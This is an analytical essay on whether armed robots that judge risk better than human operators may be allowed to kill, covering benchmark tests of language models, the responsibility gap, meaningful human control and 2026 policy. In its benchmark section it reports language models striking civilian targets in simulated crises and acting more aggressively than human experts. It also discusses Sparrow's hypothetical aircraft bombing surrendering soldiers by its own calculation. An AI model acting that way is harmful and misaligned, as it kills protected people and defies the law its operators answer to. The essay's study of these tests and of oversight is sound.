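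An automatic cutoff could do part of the human's work. Stock exchanges have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and an army could have all its robots stop after one confirmed wrongful attack. But a person or a system would still have to confirm that the attack was wrongful, and the Patriot had no means of detecting that it had shot down a friendly plane. A robot cut off by jamming also could not receive the order to stop.

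### Whether the two scores are comparable at all

Nathan Wood objects to comparing a machine's score with a human's. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, he argues that a weapon's reliability depends partly on who uses it and where. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, and a marine who regularly clears out the sand will get better results there than a novice. A weapon is reliable only if its users can predict what it will do, and an expert can predict more than a beginner. Autonomous weapons also depend on the people who maintain, arm and program them. Wood concludes that the comparison should be between people using autonomous weapons and people using traditional ones.

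He is right that a single general score is misleading. Suppose a robot misjudges 1 percent of cases in open desert and 6 percent in a town, while a teleoperator misjudges 3 percent in both. Which of them has the lower average error rate depends on how many cases of each kind the testers included. With an equal mix, the operator averages 3 percent and the robot 3.5 percent. If four-fifths of the cases are in the desert, the robot averages 2 percent and the operator still averages 3 percent.

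But this objection applies to careless comparisons, and Wood's own proposal is also a comparison. If a trained crew fields the autonomous robot, an equally trained crew operates the remote-controlled one, and both face the same town in the same weather, the results can show which team makes fewer mistakes there. The four arrangements already treat people as part of the system. His argument does increase the amount of testing needed. Three kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and two levels of crew training make 24 combinations, which would require 72,000 clean trials at 3,000 each.

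Wood also distinguishes unreliable weapons from ones that "predictably misbehave". An anti-radiation missile that hits a civilian transmitter has done what its makers built it to do, and the fault lies with whoever fired it in the wrong place. That distinction matters when assigning blame, but testers should count the strike as a wrongful attack either way. Otherwise, they could excuse any error by saying the weapon should not have been there.

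### Tests of language models

Language models don't control most armed robots, but much of the recent public testing of AI judgment about attacks has been done on language models. The earliest of three such tests is the benchmark in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), which ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In every crisis, six copies of one model each played a country for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military, five dual-use and five purely civilian targets.

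| Model | Civilian targets struck per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Share of simulations with at least one such strike |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | About two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | About one-third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | About one-sixth |

Targeting a hospital or a refugee camp as such violates the duty of distinction, so even one such strike is alarming. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after one decision would have missed this rise. Still, six countries with three actions a turn make up to 252 choices per simulation, so one strike may be a small share of the model's actions. Drinkall acknowledges that half of the actions on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has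 no human baseline. The models are also old now.

WARBENCH tested newer models, including their legal compliance, in January and February 2026. In the situations that tested compliance, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the law 92 percent of the time, and Llama 3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, did so 31 percent of the time. All three small models scored below 40 percent. Their scores matter because a robot that has to work through jamming can't consult a large model in a distant data center. When Li and colleagues compressed the small models to save memory, compliance fell as low as 7.5 percent. The uncompressed versions took about 30 seconds per decision, and almost none of their answers came within five seconds.

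The gaps between the best models are less certain. Three of the tested AI models did the scoring, using checklists written by military lawyers. When Li and colleagues checked five models as judges on 27 scenarios, the models agreed with human experts 89 percent of the time on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that scored 92 percent from one that scored 31 percent, but perhaps not from GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 88.5 percent. Even a perfect score on 136 scenarios would only show that a model's error rate is below about 2 percent.

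Models can get high scores more easily on tests of legal knowledge. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and they got between 81 and 95 percent right. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer by recognizing the legal formula, without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

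Few studies compare machines with people. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which language models and national security experts responded to the same US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. Testers should therefore run each scenario several times and report the variation, just as they would test more than one operator. The closest evidence on machines advising humans is still Kahn and colleagues' experiment with West Point cadets, but it concerned identifying a target in a survey.

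None of these tests shows how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do, and those models may do much better. The choice of model made a large difference in the tests, so "the machine" in premise 5 has to mean a particular model on particular hardware.

### A military benchmark and forecasting contests

The US military is trying to develop better measurements through DARPA's ASIMOV program, which aims to create benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a two-phase, 24-month program and compares the planned framework to Technology Readiness Levels, the scale engineers use to rate how mature a technology is. No results appear to be public yet.

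A measure of difficulty would let testers compare a robot and an operator on equally hard cases and see whether the robot had succeeded only on easy ones. A single readiness level would be open to Wood's objection, since a robot might be ready for the desert but not for a town. The program also concerns whether systems follow human ethical norms, which is a broader question than whether they estimate danger correctly.

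Outside the military, the forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests that compare bots with professional human forecasters at estimating how likely future events are. These contests avoid a common weakness of AI tests, because the bots can't have memorized answers that nobody knows yet.

If bots matched the professionals, premise 5 would be more plausible, but the result might not carry over to combat. Forecasters can look for relevant news and past cases, while a robot at a checkpoint has only a few seconds and its sensor data. Every contest question eventually has an agreed answer, which people can use to correct the bots' calibration, whereas an army may never learn who was in the car it destroyed. Averaging the forecasts of different bots also tends to cancel out their individual errors, but averaging the estimates of several copies of one robot's software would not. Finally, hardly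 anyone has a reason to arrange events so that a forecasting bot gets them wrong, but a driver with a bomb has a strong reason to look like an ordinary driver.

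## Deciding whether a better judge of risk may be given the decision

Suppose that over thousands of fair trials, a robot attacks fewer harmless people than a teleoperator does and misses no more threats. According to premise 6, armed forces should then let it act on its own judgment. Its accuracy would be a strong reason to do so, but societies don't always give a decision to whoever would make it most accurately. Criminal courts, for example, leave verdicts to juries without first checking whether a statistical model would convict fewer innocent people. Killing in war may be another decision of this kind.

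### Who answers for a wrongful attack

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a basic requirement of fighting a just war is that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin, grieving relatives can't find out who killed their family members and why, and courts have nobody to try for war crimes. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that correctly identifies a column of soldiers as having laid down their weapons and bombs them anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when the aircraft does it.

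The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. They also built it to learn from experience, so at some point they could no longer predict or control what it did. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk by launching the aircraft, much as an artillery officer accepts that a shell may land off target. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish an officer for a choice the officer's orders didn't determine. The machine itself could be held responsible only if people could punish it, and punishment requires a capacity for real suffering. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

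The result is a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to answer for what they do.

He accepts that every war involves accidents for which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically cause them. He also regards the autonomous weapons of 2007 as similar to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The robot's good test results mean fewer wrongful deaths, but they don't resolve his objection, because they don't establish who is responsible for the deaths that remain.

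Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that robots create this responsibility gap, and they use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them kill. Responsibility for those killings fell on the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the other adults who armed the children. Similarly, someone who lets a learner driver drive alone is negligent, even if the learner can nearly drive.

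This reply works well if a commander fields an unreliable robot, but less well if the robot has passed every test, because using it then doesn't seem negligent. For that case, Simpson and Müller introduce a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system must have. Setting it means weighing the cost of a better design against the value of the system, the harm it does when it fails, and who suffers that harm. They use the example of a bridge to explain how blame then works. The robot examples in the table are invented to match.

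| What went wrong | Bridge | Armed robot | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard was too low | The law allowed too weak a design | The government licensed a robot that often mistakes farmers for fighters | Public authorities |
| The product fell short of the standard | The builder put too much sand in the concrete | The maker skipped some of the required tests | Engineers |
| Someone ignored its limits | A 7-ton truck crossed a bridge rated for 5 tons | A commander sent a robot licensed for the desert into a town | The user |
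| The system met the standard and failed anyway | A flood came that engineers expect once in 300 years | The robot made one of the rare errors that the standard allows | Nobody |

Simpson and Müller accept that the last row is a separate gap, but they call it a gap in blame rather than responsibility. A company that sells the malaria drug Mefloquine may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates, even if the drug's benefits justify selling it. Similarly, a state could investigate a wrongful killing, explain it to the family and pay compensation even if no one had committed a crime. This would meet much of Sparrow's demand, but it would not provide someone to punish.

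The drug example also shows how hard the scheme would be to run. If the acceptable rate of hallucinations is 1 in 1,000, one hallucinating patient doesn't show that the drug exceeds it, so regulators have to count cases across all patients. With robots, regulators would have to count wrongful attacks, which armies often can't identify. Without that count, nobody can tell whether a death was a blameless error or the result of a robot falling short of its standard, and everyone involved has an incentive to call it blameless. The scheme therefore depends on investigating deaths after attacks as well as testing robots beforehand.

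The two sides also have different machines in mind. Simpson and Müller suggest that people stop being answerable for a system only when it can choose its own ends, and they assume that programmers will set a robot's ends. That distinction is harder to apply to systems that acquire their aims through training. If a licensed robot bombed surrendering soldiers to avoid having to guard them, Simpson and Müller could call it a malfunction, while Sparrow could call it a choice. The victims' families would probably care more about whether someone had agreed beforehand to answer for what the robot did.

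### When the remaining risk to civilians is fair

A tolerance level above zero means accepting in advance that robots will kill some civilians. Simpson and Müller think this can be fair. They rely on a principle from the philosopher James Lenman, not simply on the claim that fewer deaths are better. Under this principle, whoever imposes a risk must take all reasonable precautions for the safety of each affected person and be able to justify the risk to each of them. To illustrate, Simpson and Müller imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and compare several policies.

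| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. They could reasonably object that others' safety doesn't justify their added risk. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. H would be fairer than G because it spreads the same benefit evenly.

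Simpson and Müller argue that armed robots can be like policy G, though they may look like F because they protect one country's soldiers and expose the other country's civilians to a new danger. Let r₁ be a civilian's risk of being unjustly killed by an all-human force, and r₂ the risk from a force that includes robots. If r₂ is lower than r₁, civilians also gain, just as villagers gain from a dam that might burst but is less dangerous than the floods it prevents. H isn't available, because the soldiers have left the battlefield and the civilians can't. Simpson and Müller therefore conclude that armies may use robots only if r₂ is lower than r₁ and as low as technology allows.

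Premise 5 doesn't establish that r₂ is lower than r₁. It concerns the quality of each decision, but r₂, a person's total risk, also depends on how often the robots attack.

Judging risk better on average isn't enough either, because Lenman's principle requires a justification to each person. If the robot misjudged some group more often than soldiers do, that group would be in the same position as the unlucky million in policy F.

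The answer also depends on what the robots are compared with. Simpson and Müller compare them with an all-human force, although they note that remotely piloted weapons redistribute risk in the same way. Suppose a civilian's yearly risk is 10 in 100,000 with soldiers, 6 with autonomous robots and 4 with teleoperated ones. The autonomous robots meet the first condition, but an army that removed the operators would hardly be taking all reasonable precautions. Even if the robot is a better judge than the operator, a robot with a human veto might be safer than either alone, and the second condition would then be a reason to keep the veto.

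A critic could object that civilians who prefer the robots are only choosing between two threats from the same army. An army can't excuse killing two bystanders by saying that a more careless army would have killed three. Simpson and Müller have a partial answer, since their conditions don't excuse carelessness and allow only the errors that remain after every reasonable precaution. But the objection is strong if the war is unjust. An aggressor can't justify r₂ to its victims by comparing it with r₁, because it should not be imposing either risk.

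Simpson and Müller think some robots will meet their conditions, most obviously in air combat, underwater, in space and in nearly uninhabited areas. They also suggest robots that attack only armored vehicles and artillery crossing a border, since these targets have distinctive shapes and heat patterns. They favor regulation over a ban, but they don't conclude that such robots are permissible all things considered.

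### Whether killing by machine is disrespectful

Some critics would object to an autonomous robot even if someone answered for all its errors. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller quotes the former UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns, who held that a machine "without morality or mortality" can't do justice to the gravity of killing, even if it is more accurate than a person. Heyns wanted a human to make a new decision each time. Sparrow's version of the objection draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that whatever one person intentionally does to another, even in war, must be aimed at that person as a subject.

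Heller replies that a robot follows a rule rather than deciding to kill as a soldier does. The rule might be to fire if the camera image matches one in its database with a probability of more than 95 percent, and otherwise to keep searching. The people who chose the rule have decided to kill whoever fits it. Heller points out that Sparrow now accepts that a robot might equally well count as a tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. If so, the officer is also an obvious person to answer for the deaths. Heller's description fits a programmed rule better than a trained system, because nobody chose the exact pattern a trained system has learned to recognize.

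In 2018, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raised the related objection that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will attack, where or when, so the user's intent isn't directly linked to each attack. Heller answers that this has long been true of other weapons. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, searches for any submarine within range. Barrage fire fills an area with shells without aiming at anyone in particular. In "signature strikes", drone crews attack groups of men whose behavior matches a pattern, without knowing their names.

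These comparisons show that the critics' principle would rule out much more than robots. This is a difficulty for the critics but doesn't refute them, because some of them accept it. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody decides who will die, and many countries agreed to ban those mines in 1997. Launching a robot also requires a much less certain judgment than ordering a barrage. An officer who orders a barrage has judged that the enemy is in that place now, while an officer who launches a robot for several hours is judging what will happen over that time.

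In another version of the objection, the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen cites drone killings in Yemen to argue that people suffer more when a machine kills than when a soldier does. Heller responds that those drones had human operators and that someone hit by a missile can't tell who or what fired it. He also cites MacIntosh's suggestion that it may be worse to be killed by a person who could show pity but doesn't. Ulgen's and MacIntosh's claims are both guesses about which death people would find worse, and neither seems a good basis for policy.

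Simpson and Müller doubt that the sense of disrespect will last. Nagel admitted that convention plays a part in what counts as an insult. People no longer find artillery more disrespectful than fighting face to face, and shoppers soon got used to self-checkout machines. But shoppers choose the machine and get something out of it, unlike a robot's targets. Familiarity also doesn't make everything acceptable. Soldiers have always had the chance to mutilate enemy corpses, but doing so is still a war crime. Even if disrespect depends on convention, killing by machine is disrespectful while the convention lasts.

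Heller concedes that he can't refute someone who thinks killing by machine is dehumanizing and that avoiding it matters more than preventing mistaken deaths. But few critics hold this view without exception. He quotes Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who object that machines can't act for the right reasons but accept that cutting civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override that objection. The civilians the robot would spare deserve respect too. The objection therefore seems strong enough to outweigh a small advantage in accuracy, but not a tenfold one.

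### Sparing soldiers without endangering civilians

Sending robots protects a country's soldiers but may shift danger to civilians. Simpson and Müller reject Kasher and Yadlin's view that soldiers may reduce their own risk by tactics that increase the risk to civilians on the other side. Other philosophers also reject it, including Michael Walzer, a leading theorist of just war. Rejecting it makes Simpson and Müller's own case harder to prove, because if soldiers' safety did come first, robots might be permissible even where they made civilians less safe.

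The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues from the duty owed to soldiers. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk that a just mission doesn't require. Heller agrees, and reports that Strawser infers an obligation to fight remotely whenever possible. This is a good argument for replacing a soldier at a checkpoint with a robot, but not for replacing a teleoperator in Nevada, who is already safe. It applies better to Ukraine, where many drone pilots work close to the front, though an army could instead protect them by moving them farther away if the control link allowed it.

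Heller supports premise 6 more directly by citing Protocol I, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. He argues that if a state has an autonomous weapon that would reduce civilian casualties, the law would require the state to use it. Even Heyns thought there could be such an obligation. The duty would apply only under the conditions in which the robot had proved safer. If a robot outperformed operators in the desert, the state would not have to use it in a town on that basis. If a human veto made the robot safer still, the same duty of care would favor the veto.

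All these arguments assume the war will happen either way, but robots may also make war more likely. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons. A democracy that expects to lose few soldiers will find it easier to start a war. He adds that weapons that kill fewer civilians remove another reason for restraint, which he says critics overlook. He replies that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect. That fairly answers the charge that robots are uniquely bad, but it doesn't make the harm smaller. If robots halved the deaths in each war but led a country to fight three wars instead of one, total deaths would rise by half.

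Teleoperated robots make war easier to wage in much the same way as autonomous ones, but their operators can refuse to take part. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that robots concentrate power and weaken the hope that soldiers will refuse to fight in unjust wars. An army that needs thousands of operators still depends on their cooperation, while an army of autonomous robots could manage with far fewer people. Testing how well a robot judges an approaching car would not measure the loss of the operators' power to refuse.

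### Robots with no life to protect

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood accepts the main claims made for autonomous robots and concludes that they should not be lethal. If robots aim better than soldiers, process information faster, and can move closer to a doubtful target because losing a machine matters much less than losing a person, they should rarely need to kill. An army usually wins by making enemy soldiers unable to fight, and wounding them often achieves this as well as killing them. A robot with excellent aim could shoot at the arms, legs or lower torso.

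The legal part of Wood's argument depends on treating a robot as a weapon rather than a soldier. The law generally allows a soldier to shoot to kill an enemy combatant. But Protocol I bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned exploding bullets because they made death inevitable when disabling a soldier was enough. Wood argues that designing a robot to kill would break the same rule if it could win without killing. States also have to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they adopt it, so they must show that the lethal design is necessary.

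Heller suggests that a victim might prefer an instant death from a machine's well-aimed shot to bleeding slowly from a soldier's poor one, but Wood warns that robots aiming at vital organs could push death rates far above what is normal in war. A study for the ICRC proposed that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering if more than 25 percent of its casualties die in the field, or more than 5 percent in the hospital. A robot could exceed those limits because of its accuracy.

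Wood admits that a bullet in the leg can also kill, especially where there is no doctor, but his argument is about what the robot should aim to do. A more serious difficulty is that disabling a person doesn't always remove the danger. A wounded driver may still be able to set off a bomb. Wood's argument is therefore strongest when the robot is protecting only itself, and weaker when it is protecting a crowd. A robot that never aimed to kill might also injure many more harmless people, because the threshold for using a weapon is lower when a mistake does less harm.

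Many autonomous weapons carry explosives, and nobody can fire a Hellfire missile non-lethally. Wood answers that small drones with light arms might be cheaper and more useful in towns, since a Hellfire costs about $117,000 and a rifle round costs cents. Where killing is necessary, he would have the robot ask a human for permission first. To avoid delay, a human could give blanket permission in advance.

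That last concession weakens his proposal considerably. A commander who gives blanket permission at the start of a mission hasn't approved any particular killing, and from then on the robot is a lethal autonomous weapon. If a human has to approve each killing, the army again needs the time and the radio link that autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary. Still, Wood shows that premise 6 combines two decisions. Armed forces could let a robot act on its own judgment when it moves, warns, blocks a road or disables a vehicle, but require a specific human decision before it kills. Canning, the engineer who wanted robots to target only other machines, once described an extreme example of nonlethal action, in which a robot takes a soldier's rifle, saws it in half and gives it back.

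### What meaningful human control would require

Many campaigners want to limit autonomy by requiring meaningful human control, which means that people understand an attack well enough, and have enough time and power over it, to answer for it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty banning weapons that don't allow such control. Seventy states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, issued a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN in 2022, but Heller notes that they disagreed about what meaningful human control requires.

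On a strict interpretation of human control, a person has to judge each attack. Heller quotes Amoroso and Tamburrini, who consider it illegitimate for a weapon to take a life without human judgment. They acknowledge that the weapon's greater accuracy could favor its use if only the consequences mattered. On a looser interpretation, people can exercise control earlier, by setting the tight limits on place and target that Nathan Wood considers sufficient. The Mark 46 torpedo is a plausible example, because a helicopter crew drops it after a sonar contact and it can attack only submarines within its range.

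The looser interpretation also helps with the responsibility gap. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame officers for what they couldn't control. But an officer can fairly be held responsible for the result if they know how often a robot errs in that kind of terrain and set its boundaries and a time limit. An officer who releases a poorly understood system over a city for a day can't control each attack, but can fairly be held responsible for releasing it.

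A person who approves each attack controls it only if they understand enough to refuse when they should. Sparrow asks whether a fighter pilot is to blame for an attack if the pilot relied on AI that had wrongly identified the target. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each suspect Lavender identified had the final say, but they probably had less control than a crew that drops a torpedo on a known submarine.

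Heller would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", in which humans check the weapon before approving it. This would suit Simpson and Müller's proposal that public authorities license types of robot, as they license drugs. But a certificate can only cover the conditions that the testers considered, so somebody still has to judge whether today's mission falls within those conditions.

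Who issues the certificate also matters. A government that approves a bridge answers to the people who will cross it, but when it approves its own army's robots, it answers to voters who gain safer soldiers, while most of the risk falls on foreigners who can't vote. Simpson and Müller assign international organizations a role in holding badly governed states to account. Well-governed states have this conflict of interest too, which is a reason to agree on at least part of the standard internationally.

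### The rules in December 2026

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons sets such a standard. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is loose enough to allow a human in, on or out of the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the latest revision for keeping the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported at the time. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updated definitions because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

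U.S. policy assigns some of the duties in Simpson and Müller's scheme. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic tests that provide "sufficient confidence" in a system. According to the U.S. Department of War, people who authorize or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. But "sufficient confidence" doesn't specify how many wrongful attacks are too many, as a tolerance level would have to.

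Congress may give part of this policy the force of law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026. The bill would require systems to be "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators can exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force. The word "employed" would help close the gap in current policy on how units use these weapons.

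Military planning is moving toward less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop, and acknowledges that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both could be true, since the official was describing current systems and the doctrine concerns future ones.

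Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Before their conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing without human control. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that this effort failed. On November 21 the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

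An expert group will now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding commitments.

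The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Simpson and Müller would probably accept the ban on unpredictable weapons, because nobody can show that such a weapon meets a tolerance level. They would find it harder to accept the ban on weapons that directly target people, because it would apply even to a robot that made civilians safer. That ban fits better with the argument from respect, and with Wood's view that a human should make any decision to kill.

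The United States and China also reached some understanding when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) No written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. That is close to Bessent's account but doesn't mention military decisions.

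Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first wording could require a person to take part in every attack. The second would let a general order an offensive and then release a thousand drones that chose their own targets. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.
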